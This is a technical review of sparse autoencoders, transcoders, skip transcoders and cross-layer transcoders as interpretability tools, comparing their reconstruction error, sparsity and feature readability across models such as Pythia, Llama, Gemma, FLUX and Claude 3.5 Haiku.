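# Transcoders versus sparse autoencoders: reconstruction fidelity, sparsity and interpretability as dictionaries grow

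## What the four methods compute and how they are measured

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model processes, both describe the model's internal activity as a short list of active features from a large learned dictionary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs a vector of internal activity from that same vector. A transcoder predicts the output of one part of the model from that part's input. A skip transcoder adds a linear shortcut, and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a single feature contribute to many layers. Researchers judge all four by how closely they reproduce the model, how few features they use at a time and how easily people can tell what a feature represents. All three results depend on dictionary size and on measurement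 choices, which differ between papers.

The part of the model in question is usually the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token. In each layer, an attention step first brings in information from other tokens, and then the MLP layer processes each token position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the neurons.

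Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured this mixing in a small model. They trained a five-layer transformer on children's stories and let only eight neurons per MLP layer fire on each token, which made the neurons interpretable. They then trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the dense MLP blended about 150 of the interpretable neurons.

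### The four methods in one notation

The vector $x$ is the input to an MLP layer, $y$ is the layer's output, and $\hat y$ is the dictionary's reconstruction of $y$. The list $a$ holds the activations of all features, and the function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero. The encoder matrix $E$ determines when each feature is active, and each column of the decoder matrix $D$ is the vector that one feature contributes to $\hat y$. The constants $b$ and $c$ are learned.

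| Method | Input | Feature activations | Reconstruction | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on MLP outputs | $y$ | $a=\sigma(Ey+b)$ | $\hat y=Da+c$ | $y$ |
| Transcoder | $x$ | $a=\sigma(Ex+b)$ | $\hat y=Da+c$ | $y$ |
| Skip transcoder | $x$ | $a=\sigma(Ex+b)$ | $\hat y=Da+Sx+c$ | $y$ |
| CLT | $x_l$ at every layer $l$ | $a_l=\sigma(E_l x_l)$ | $\hat y_l=\sum_{k\le l}D_{k\to l}\,a_k$ | $y_l$ at every layer $l$ |

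The first three share one loss, a squared error plus a penalty $P$ on activity with weight $\lambda$:

$$\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\lambda P(a)$$

A CLT's loss is the same sum added up over all layers. With TopK, described below, the penalty drops out.

SAEs can be trained on activations anywhere in a model, and many are trained on the residual stream. The SAE to compare with a transcoder is one trained on MLP outputs, because both then have the same target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), who use transcoders to trace computations through MLP layers, point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that the two losses differ only in the error term. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies both methods to an image generator and also gives them the same target, so that their errors are directly comparable. The tasks still differ, because an SAE only has to find a compact code for an input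 that is also its target, while a transcoder has to approximate the nonlinear function that turns $x$ into $y$.

That is hard to do with only a few features. As long as the same $k$ features stay active, a transcoder's output is a linear function of $x$ with rank at most $k$, so it can vary in at most $k$ independent directions. The MLP layer's own local linear map has a much higher rank. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed the skip transcoder to get around this limit. It adds a matrix $S$ that handles the linear part of the layer and leaves the rest to the features. $S$ acts on every token and has no sparsity penalty. The paper leaves interpreting $S$ to future work.

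The CLT formula comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which used CLTs to build an interpretable replacement for a model's MLP layers. A feature at layer 3 reads the residual stream at layer 3 and has a separate decoder vector for layer 3 and each later layer. The CLT's output for layer 10 is therefore a sum over active features from layers 1 to 10. In a one-layer model, a CLT is a plain transcoder.

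### How L1, TopK and JumpReLU set sparsity

The oldest recipe uses a plain ReLU for $\sigma$ and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations. This penalty distorts the result because it depends on the size of each activation as well as its presence. Suppose a feature's encoder gives 3.0 on tokens where the feature belongs and up to 0.5 on tokens where it does not. A plain ReLU lets the false 0.5 through. Lowering the encoder's constant by 0.5 removes it but also reduces the true value to 2.5. In addition, $\lambda$ controls the number of active features only indirectly, so researchers have to search for the value that gives the sparsity they want.

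JumpReLU separates the two decisions by leaving a value untouched if it exceeds a learned threshold and setting it to zero otherwise. With a threshold of 1, the example gives exactly 0 and 3.0. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty directly on the number of active features. This number changes in jumps and gives no gradient to train on, so they estimated one from values close to the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues combine JumpReLU with a tanh penalty, which levels off for large activations and so behaves more like a count than L1 does.

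TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and zeroes the others, so there is no sparsity coefficient to search for. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used it for SAEs on GPT-4. Its drawback is that easy and hard tokens get the same $k$. BatchTopK, a variant, shares one budget of nonzero values among all tokens in a training batch, but it needs fixed thresholds when there is no batch to rank.

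These details can change a result by several points. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base with a target of 360 active features per token across all layers. The TopK versions met this target exactly. JumpReLU got no lower than 452 and still had the worst fit. BatchTopK fell to 289 when thresholds replaced ranking, and its unexplained variance rose from 26.98% to 29.04%.

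### One small layer, worked through

Suppose a layer takes a single number $x$ and computes $y=|x|$, and the data contain only −3, −1, 1 and 3. All constants are set to zero.

An SAE receives the outputs 3, 1, 1 and 3. One feature, equal to $y$, rebuilds them perfectly.

A plain transcoder receives $x$ and needs two features. A single ReLU feature plus a constant can only rise or only fall as $x$ grows, whereas the output falls from 3 to 1 and then rises again. The best fit with one feature leaves two thirds of the variance unexplained. Two features fit the output exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a version of this problem with many dimensions. The transcoders learned this pair of features without special help under a tanh penalty, but learned duplicate features under a standard L1 penalty.

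A skip transcoder is back to one feature, because |x| = 2ReLU(x) − x and the skip map supplies the −x.

| $x$ | $y$ | SAE feature | Transcoder: ReLU(x) | Transcoder: ReLU(−x) | Skip transcoder: ReLU(x) | Skip map: −x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

All three reconstructions are perfect, but the features represent different information. The SAE's feature represents the size of the layer's output, which is the same for inputs of −3 and 3. The transcoder's two features distinguish the conditions that produce that output, since one is active for positive inputs and the other for negative inputs. Olah describes this difference as SAEs modeling representation and transcoders modeling computation.

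The count of active features can also mislead, because it leaves out the skip map. The SAE and the plain transcoder each average one active feature per input. The skip transcoder averages one half. It has no active features for negative inputs, where the skip map produces the correct output.

### Width, fit and readability

Dictionary width is the number of features available, whether or not they fire. Zhuo and colleagues give it per layer (32,768, or about 1.2 million for the whole model), while Ameisen and colleagues give totals over all layers. Width can overstate a dictionary's usable size because some features are dead, meaning they never fire. In the Qwen comparison, 41.2% of the JumpReLU features were dead by the end of training, compared with about 3% of the TopK features.

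L0 is the average number of features active per token. Reconstruction error is the share of the target's variance that the dictionary misses:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\bar y\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar y$ is the mean output. A score of 0 is a perfect fit, and a dictionary that always outputs the mean scores 1. Papers tend to average this error over a model's layers, which hides large differences between them. With ten active features at every layer, Zhuo and colleagues found errors of 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last.

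Reconstruction error counts errors in every part of $y$ equally, including parts that later layers don't use. Loss increase measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when researchers replace the original activation with the dictionary's output. Some papers rescale this number against the loss increase from setting the activation to zero, which can make a poor dictionary look good. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million features scored 98.2% on such a scale, but with its reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

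Interpretability is commonly measured with an automated score. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline in which a language model receives 40 short passages on which a feature fires and writes an explanation. Using only this explanation, a second model predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a new passage, which gives the detection score, and whether the correct tokens are marked in a passage, which gives the fuzzing score. When half the passages are active, guessing gives 50%. An explanation that names the right token but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, which is a reason to report both scores. The skip transcoder paper averages them.

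Both scores measure only when a feature fires, not what its decoder writes, and no score covers the skip map. The pipeline's designers found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The feature has a simple effect but no simple trigger, so its detection score was a mediocre 0.6. The passages are also only 32 tokens long, which is too short for a feature that depends on earlier text.

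At a fixed width, reconstruction error falls as L0 rises, because each additional active feature gives the reconstruction another vector to use. But there are then more features to read, and they tend to be harder to explain. One trained dictionary is a single point on the curve of error against L0. If method A reaches an error of 20% with 50 active features and method B reaches 25% with 30, neither is better on both measures. A Pareto improvement is a gain on one measure without a loss on the other. To claim one for a whole method, researchers train it at several sparsity levels and compare the curves. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs and skip transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*, and Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page lists them at a range of widths and L0 values.

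Even a better curve can mislead when dictionary widths differ. A wider dictionary has more specialised features to pick from, so it can more easily reach a low error at the same L0. For this reason, Gao and colleagues call comparing errors across widths "not a fair comparison". They give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token, which could hold a feature for every possible vector and so fit perfectly while explaining nothing.

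### When two dictionaries are comparable

L0 is the easiest number to misread because some papers report it for all layers combined and others for a single layer. Zhuo and colleagues' L0 of 360 is a total across 36 layers, an average of ten per layer. Paulo and colleagues' single-layer transcoders each use 32, 64 or 128 active features, so a set covering 36 layers would total 1,152 at the lowest setting.

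Dividing a CLT's total L0 by the number of layers understates how many features contribute to the average MLP output, because CLT features write to many layers. For example, if a CLT has ten active features at each of 36 layers, its L0 is ten per layer, but the last layer's output draws on all 360 features and the average output draws on 185. With a per-layer transcoder of the same L0, each output draws on ten. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* when they compared transcoders with their own method, which splits up a model's weights instead of its activations. They reported sparsity in three ways: active units per component, active units that feed into each MLP reconstruction, and total active parameters.

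Width has the same problem. If a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders have equal numbers of features, their encoders are the same size, but the CLT has more decoder parameters by a factor of about half the number of layers. For a 36-layer model, the CLT has 18.5 times as many decoder parameters and nearly ten times as many parameters overall. If the two had equal numbers of parameters instead, the per-layer transcoders would have almost ten times as many features. For skip transcoders, it makes little difference whether features or parameters are matched. If the residual stream has $d$ dimensions, the skip map adds as many parameters as $d/2$ extra features would, which is a small addition to a dictionary many times wider than $d$.

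The third way to match methods is by training compute, which is perhaps closest to the decision a research team faces. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses per-layer transcoders, describes CLTs as generally sparser at a given error but says they take more compute and memory to train. At equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs ahead of per-layer transcoders on some metrics and about level on others, because a CLT needs far fewer features in total to reach the same performance.

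## Transcoders and skip transcoders against sparse autoencoders at a single layer

The simplest way to compare the methods is to replace one MLP layer's output at a time and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Dunefsky and colleagues ran the first careful test of this kind in 2024. Their main aim, ahead of better reconstruction, was to trace how one feature activates another across MLP layers, which is hard to do with SAEs.

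### Fixed connections between features

Suppose one SAE describes the input to an MLP layer and another describes its output. An SAE feature is usually a mixture of very many neurons, so an early feature affects a later one through all of those neurons, and each neuron's response depends on the rest of the input. A researcher might find that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one sentence without knowing whether it always does, or whether English surnames would do the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, makes the general point that standard SAEs do not explain the nonlinear transformations that produce the activations.

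Transcoders split the connection into two factors. An active feature $i$ adds its decoder vector $d_i$, multiplied by its activation $a_i$, to the residual stream. A feature $j$ in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector $e_j$. So feature $i$ contributes

$$a_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

to the sum that decides whether feature $j$ fires. The activation changes with the text, but the dot product depends only on the trained weights. If it is 0.5, an activation of 4 adds 2 on any input. The formula covers the direct path between two features at the same token. For paths that run through attention, Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention pattern as given, so their method does not explain why the model attends where it does.

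Researchers can study the fixed factor without running the model on any text. The dot products of a feature's encoder vector with the model's token embeddings show which tokens activate it directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT2-small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly the endings of Polish surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues used similar evidence to infer that another feature fires on semicolons in parenthetical citations, before looking at the passages that activate it. Those passages confirmed the inference.

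### The first curves and a blind rating

This convenience is of little use if transcoders reproduce the layer badly. To test how well they do, Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and MLP-output SAEs for GPT2-small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, using several strengths of the L1 penalty, and measured next-token loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. On all three models, transcoders matched or beat SAEs on loss at the same L0, and the gap seemed to widen on the larger models. However, they tuned the learning rate on transcoders and, to save compute, reused it for the SAEs. They acknowledge that SAEs might have come out ahead with other settings.

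They also rated 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 1 uninterpretable. For the SAE, the counts were 38, 8 and 4. The difference in the share judged interpretable is six percentage points, with a standard error of about eight, so it doesn't show that either method is better.

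A larger difference appeared among the interpretable features. Sixteen of the 38 SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder features. But the SAE in this rating was trained on the MLP layer's inputs, so that both encoders would receive the same vectors, whereas the SAEs in the loss curves were trained on the layer's outputs. The ratings and loss curves therefore don't show that transcoders match or beat the same SAE on both interpretability and fit.

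### Readability and loss on four models

Paulo and colleagues measured both on the same dictionaries in their 2025 paper on skip transcoders. They trained skip transcoders and MLP-output SAEs on Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and plain transcoders on Pythia-160M only. Each dictionary had between 32,768 (2<sup>15</sup>) and 131,072 (2<sup>17</sup>) features and was trained on 8 billion tokens. They used TopK with $k$ set to 32, 64 or 128, so the methods had exactly the same number of active features at each setting.

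Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested the explanations, using 50 passages on which each feature fires and 50 on which it doesn't. The table averages the detection and fuzzing scores over about 500 features per dictionary. The loss increase is a percentage of the original model's loss.

| Model | Width | $k$ | Score: SAE | Score: plain | Score: skip | Loss: SAE | Loss: plain | Loss: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
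| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 72.4 | 82.1 | 83.7 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 69.5 | 80.6 | 84.0 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 75.6 | – | 86.7 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 74.5 | – | 82.6 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 78.2 | – | 82.1 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

The skip transcoder beats the SAE on both measures in every row. The plain transcoder's features score about ten points higher than the SAE's, but it damages the model's predictions more than the SAE does. In all five layers tested after the first, the plain transcoder also explained less variance than the SAE and raised the loss more. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) interprets these results the same way, noting that plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs and that the skip connection fixes this. The title *Transcoders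 Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* is therefore accurate for both kinds of transcoder, but only the skip transcoder also beats the SAE on loss.

The plain transcoder's loss increase rose from 1.23% to 1.46% when $k$ doubled, although a larger $k$ should reduce it. This may reflect a poor training run, and it is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the smaller gaps in the table.

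Gemma shows the largest gap in loss, but this result also deserves less weight because its SAEs were probably badly trained. They explained only 16–22% of the variance in the four layers tested, compared with 67–82% for the skip transcoders. SAEs explained 58–93% on Llama and 76–99% on Pythia-160M. On Llama, where the SAE baseline is better, the skip transcoder had a lower loss increase in five of eight layers and tied in the other three.

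The table can't isolate the effect of width, because the wider dictionaries belong to different models. The skip transcoder's lead in readability is 11 points on Pythia-160M at $k=32$, 8 on Llama and 4 on Gemma, but this decline could come from the models or their training data as easily as from dictionary width. A separate comparison tested all three methods at several widths, presumably on Pythia-160M, the only model with plain transcoders. At 32,768, 65,536 and 131,072 features, the skip transcoders had the lowest loss increase and the highest scores, so their lead held over a fourfold increase in width, at least on a small model.

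### Why transcoder features may be easier to explain

Paulo and colleagues also found that explanations of transcoder features were more accurate on passages where the feature fires only weakly, and produced fewer false positives. They take this as a sign that each feature represents a single concept whether it fires weakly or strongly.

Another possible reason is that the two encoders read from different places. A transcoder feature depends on a linear reading of the layer's input, while an SAE feature on MLP outputs can fire on different inputs that produce the same output, as in the earlier $|x|$ example. The automated scores measure only whether an explanation predicts when a feature fires, so they may favour features that read the layer's input.

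The blind rating by Dunefsky and colleagues fits this reading, because their SAE was also trained on MLP inputs and the two methods came close to a tie. But that rating covered 50 features per method, judged by hand on a different model. A direct test would run the automated pipeline on SAEs trained on MLP inputs. If those scored as well as transcoders, the transcoders' readability advantage would come from the choice of input and not from learning the layer's function.

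The methods were closer on two other tests. One of these, sparse probing, tests whether a simple classifier trained on a few features can recognise properties of a text, such as its sentiment or language. Paulo and colleagues call the results similar, with a small lead for skip transcoders in later layers. Skip transcoders were ahead in five of six layers on Pythia-160M and four of seven on Llama, but behind in all three Gemma layers with scores for both methods. Nearly all the gaps were under five points. Even a tie is mildly surprising, since training doesn't reward a transcoder for preserving information that the MLP layer doesn't use.

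Feature absorption happens when a specific feature activates in place of a general one on inputs the general feature should cover. For example, a feature for words starting with L might not activate on "lion" because a separate "lion" feature does. SAEs had less absorption than skip transcoders in 11 of the 18 layers tested across three models, but the results varied widely between layers. In Llama's first layer, the SAE scored 80.7 and the skip transcoder 4.7, where lower is better. In layer 14, the scores were 0.1 and 52.0. Paulo and colleagues did not expect transcoders to fix absorption, because transcoders change what a dictionary predicts but not how its features compete.

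### What the skip map adds, and what L0 leaves out

The skip map is meant to lift the rank limit described earlier. Pythia-160M's residual stream has 768 dimensions, but under that limit, a small change of input can move a plain transcoder's output in only 32 independent directions when $k=32$. Adding the skip map's matrix $S$ can raise that number to 768. Because $S$ applies the same linear map to every input, the features only have to supply the part of each output that this map doesn't produce.

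How much the limit worsens reconstruction in practice depends on the layer's inputs. If they vary mainly in a few directions, a low-rank map may be good enough. The effect was noticeable on Pythia-160M, where adding the skip map cut the unexplained variance from 25.7% to 12.6% in layer 4 and from 15.6% to 11.2% in layer 10.

SAEs have the same rank limit, but they can't use a skip map to get around it, because an SAE with one would learn to copy its input to its output without using any features. The skip transcoder therefore has an advantage with no SAE equivalent, and L0 doesn't count it. In Pythia-160M, the skip map $S$ is a dense matrix with about 590,000 entries. If an MLP layer were entirely linear, a skip transcoder could fit it perfectly with an L0 of zero without explaining what the layer does.

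Researchers could measure how close real layers come to that extreme by checking how much variance a linear map alone explains. Paulo and colleagues suggest such a comparison as future work. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), which applied a skip transcoder with $k=32$ to the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, also leaves a deeper analysis of the linear map for future work.

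The objection is weaker when the goal is to trace connections. Suppose an earlier feature's decoder vector enters a layer, passes through its skip map and reaches a later feature. The contribution along this path is $a_i\,(e_j\cdot S d_i)$, which is still an activation multiplied by a fixed weight, so the skip map keeps the property that made transcoders attractive. The objection still applies when the goal is to describe what a layer does, because a list of 32 readable features is incomplete if a large part of the output comes through $S$, even if the features have a high average score.

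McDougall and colleagues see this division of labour as an advantage. An MLP layer partly carries existing features forward in a rotated or rescaled form, and they argue that a linear map represents this more faithfully than new features would. They trained transcoders with and without skip maps on Gemma 3 and found that the skip maps lowered reconstruction error at a given L0. This supports the earlier result on newer models and with JumpReLU instead of TopK, though it compares transcoders only with each other, not with sparse autoencoders.

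McDougall and colleagues' release, Gemma Scope 2, could be used for a much better test of transcoders against SAEs, but they don't report one. For every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, it includes MLP-output SAEs and both kinds of transcoder at about 16,000 and 256,000 features, with target L0 values of 10 and 100.

### A layer whose features are known

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which features a dictionary should find. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse model on children's stories. Its neurons are interpretable, so the researchers treated the neurons of one layer as the ground truth. They trained a plain transcoder and an SAE on that layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active, the same numbers as in the layer. For each neuron, they then looked for the decoder vector in each dictionary that was most similar to the vector the neuron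 adds to the residual stream.

The transcoder's average cosine similarity (1 is a perfect match) to the true vectors was 0.709, compared with 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also had a lower reconstruction error, at 0.01 compared with 0.038.

The design favours the transcoder because the layer computes its output in almost exactly the same way as a TopK transcoder. The layer multiplies its input by a matrix, keeps the eight largest positive values and multiplies them by a second matrix. The transcoder could therefore reach zero error by copying the layer's weights.

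Korznikov and colleagues reply that the setting also suits SAEs, since every output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list of 8,192, which is what an SAE assumes. They also removed the exact match between transcoder and layer by using four or 16 active features, BatchTopK, or a Matryoshka variant that trains nested dictionaries of different sizes. The transcoder scored better on every measure in each case. With four active features, the similarities were 0.661 for the transcoder and 0.378 for the SAE.

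This answers only part of the worry. The SAE's decoder can hold the true vectors, but its encoder must also identify which eight of them are present from their sum. With 8,192 vectors packed into 256 dimensions, many overlap, and a single matrix multiplication can't fully separate them. The transcoder's encoder takes the layer's input, from which the layer itself selects its neurons with one matrix multiplication. All the variants keep this advantage and the matched width, which nobody would know in a normal model. The experiment is good evidence that the layer's input contains information about its computation that is hard to recover from its output, but weaker evidence about how large the benefit would be in a dense MLP layer, where many neurons fire at once.

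### An image model

*DifFRACT* compares transcoders with SAEs in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that has separate text and image streams, each with its own MLP layers. The paper trains one transcoder and one SAE for each stream at an early, a middle and a late block, which gives six pairs. All have 49,152 features and the same architecture and training setup. The only difference is that the transcoders read the MLP layer's input and the SAEs read its output. In all six pairs, the transcoder's error at matched L0 was comparable to or modestly lower than the SAE's. The paper examines only the transcoders' features, so it doesn't compare the two methods on readability.

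These were plain transcoders, which fit worse than SAEs on Pythia-160M, so the two results seem to conflict. The studies used different sparsity rules. *DifFRACT* and Dunefsky and colleagues both used ReLU with an L1 penalty and found that plain transcoders did at least as well as SAEs, whereas Paulo and colleagues used TopK and found that they did worse. But the models, tuning and data also differ, and none of the three studies changes the sparsity rule alone. So on an ordinary MLP layer, a plain transcoder may fit slightly better or slightly worse than an SAE.

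### Where SAEs are still needed

Unlike transcoders, SAEs do not need a component to imitate, so they can be trained on the residual stream as well as on MLP and attention outputs, as in Gemma Scope 2. Residual-stream SAEs are the natural choice for studying what information a model holds at a given point, regardless of which layer added it. However, McDougall and colleagues found that inserting them consistently increased loss more than inserting SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, although the share of unexplained variance was roughly the same.

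Paulo and colleagues point out that a skip transcoder can be turned into a model of the residual stream by adding the identity matrix $I$ to its skip map. The stream after the MLP layer is the old stream plus the layer's output, so the prediction becomes

$$x+\hat y = Da+(S+I)\,x+c.$$

This predicts the whole residual stream, but the features still describe only what the one layer adds, because everything already in the stream passes through the dense matrix $S+I$. Paulo and colleagues could not run two standard SAE benchmarks, on unlearning and on erasing concepts, for the same reason. Both benchmarks require the features to contain all the information at a given position in the residual stream.

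They nevertheless recommend transcoders for training dictionaries on several layers. Residual-stream SAEs at neighbouring layers learn very similar features, and much of the compute therefore goes into relearning them, whereas dictionaries on neighbouring MLP layers learn different features.

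## Cross-layer transcoders, wider dictionaries and replacing every MLP layer

A dictionary that fits one layer well can still fail when dictionaries replace every MLP layer at once. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, which is how closely a dictionary matches each MLP layer's output, from replacement, which is how closely the whole modified model's predictions match the original model's. Researchers who use transcoders to trace a computation from prompt to output care about both, because the computation involves all the layers.

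### Why errors compound

In a single-layer test, the dictionary receives the original model's activations. When researchers replace every layer, the dictionary at layer 10 receives a residual stream that already contains errors from layers 1 to 9. Let $M$ be the real MLP layer, $T$ its transcoder, $x$ the original input and $\delta$ the accumulated error in that input. The difference between the two outputs is

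$$T(x+\delta)-M(x)=\underbrace{T(x)-M(x)}_{\text{reconstruction error}}+\underbrace{T(x+\delta)-T(x)}_{\text{response to earlier errors}}$$

Standard training uses only clean inputs, so it reduces the transcoder's reconstruction error but not its response to errors from earlier layers. That response can be large if the change in input, $\delta$, pushes a feature over its threshold or switches off one that should be active. Attention layers also read the altered residual stream and can pass the error to other tokens.

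Bushnaq and colleagues separate these effects by evaluating transcoders with one layer replaced, with all layers replaced but every encoder still receiving clean activations, and with all layers replaced and errors passed from layer to layer. Transcoders that exactly replicated the MLP layers' computation would score about the same in all three tests. *DifFRACT* makes the same point about image generation, where a small error in each block can build up over 16 layers and four denoising steps.

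### Attribution graphs and their two scores

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic define a replacement model as the original model with every MLP output replaced by a cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) reconstruction. To study one prompt, they use a local replacement model, which adds back the CLT's errors at every layer and token and fixes attention patterns and normalisation factors at the original model's values for that prompt. Its output matches the original model's exactly, but only because it adds back the errors.

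An attribution graph describes the local replacement model on that prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens and the errors. An edge shows how much one node contributes to another's input. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher can't trace a computation back past them.

Two scores measure how much of the graph avoids error nodes. Zhuo and colleagues set out the calculation in full. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, which gives a matrix $\hat A$. The matrix $B=\hat A+\hat A^2+\hat A^3+\dots$ then adds up the influence of one node on another over paths of every length. For an output token $t$,

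$$\text{replacement}=\sum_{e}B_{t,e}\qquad\qquad\text{completeness}=\frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

where $e$ runs over the prompt's tokens and $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that comes from nodes other than errors. The output itself counts in the completeness average with a weight of one. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from prompt to output through features alone, whereas completeness gives partial credit for paths that start at an error node.

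The replacement score depends heavily on the length of the path. Suppose a path runs through three features in a row, and each feature and the output receive 80% of their input from nodes other than errors. Completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. If a single feature replaced all three, completeness would still be 0.80, but the replacement score would be 0.8², or 0.64. CLTs tend to shorten paths, so they can get a higher replacement score without a smaller error at any layer.

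The graph includes the corrections, so the replacement score does not test whether the replacement model works on its own. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* therefore classes the score as a measure of reconstruction. To assess replacement, the paper measures how often the replacement and original models agree on the most likely next token, and how far apart their predicted probabilities are (the KL divergence).

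### Anthropic's CLTs

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of increasing size on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The smallest had 300,000 features in total. The largest gave these results, with features and L0 summed over all layers:

| Model | Features | L0 | Reconstruction error | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | about 11.5% | about 3 billion |
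| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% | about 16 billion |

The error on Haiku is nearly twice as high despite three times as many features. This fits Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that SAEs trained on larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error at a fixed L0.

Without error corrections, the 18-layer model's replacement with the largest CLT chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were short passages on which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Excluding confident predictions probably made the test harder, and excluding wrong ones may have made it easier, so the match rate on ordinary text could be higher or lower than 50%.

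As the CLT grew, the match rate and two automated measures of interpretability rose, and reconstruction error fell. The number of training steps also grew, almost in proportion to the number of features, so the gains combine the effects of a wider dictionary and longer training. On Haiku, the researchers also raised the sparsity penalty with size, and L0 fell.

Interpretability may also rise because features fire more rarely as the dictionary grows. If L0 stays at 88 while the dictionary grows from 300,000 to 10 million features, the average feature goes from firing on one token in 3,400 to one in 114,000. McDougall and colleagues found that rarer features tend to get higher interpretability scores, at least in SAEs on Gemma 3 1B. In the same SAEs, however, greater width had no significant effect on the scores.

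Explanations of rare features are also easy to overrate. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covers every use of "stop" scores well on a measure that mostly rewards finding the feature's active tokens, even though it also predicts activity on many tokens where the feature is inactive. They warn that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

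Narrow features can be inconvenient even when each has a good explanation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features seemed to become less general as the CLT grew. They had to group related features by hand to make their graphs readable.

Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer transcoders on error, L0 and interpretability. Both did much better than the model's own neurons, with neuron activations below a threshold set to zero. The comparison did not include an SAE baseline.

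Ameisen and colleagues report replacement scores of 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders on a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Completeness on this prompt was almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78, much as in the path-length example above. They also plot averages over 260 prompts but do not state the values. They describe the move from per-layer transcoders to CLTs as the biggest improvement in method, and the returns from adding features as large but diminishing.

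### Tests at matched size

Comparing CLTs with per-layer transcoders at equal numbers of features favours CLTs, which have many more decoder parameters. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, compared the two methods on GPT-2 small at roughly equal numbers of parameters. The per-layer transcoders had 131,072 features per layer and about 2.4 billion parameters across the 12 layers. The CLT had 32,768 features per layer and about 2.3 billion parameters.

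With a quarter as many features, CLTs still generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders at the same L0, up to a few hundred active features per token. The per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B. The result with fewer features is better evidence for the CLT design than a comparison at equal width, although path length may still explain part of the gap.

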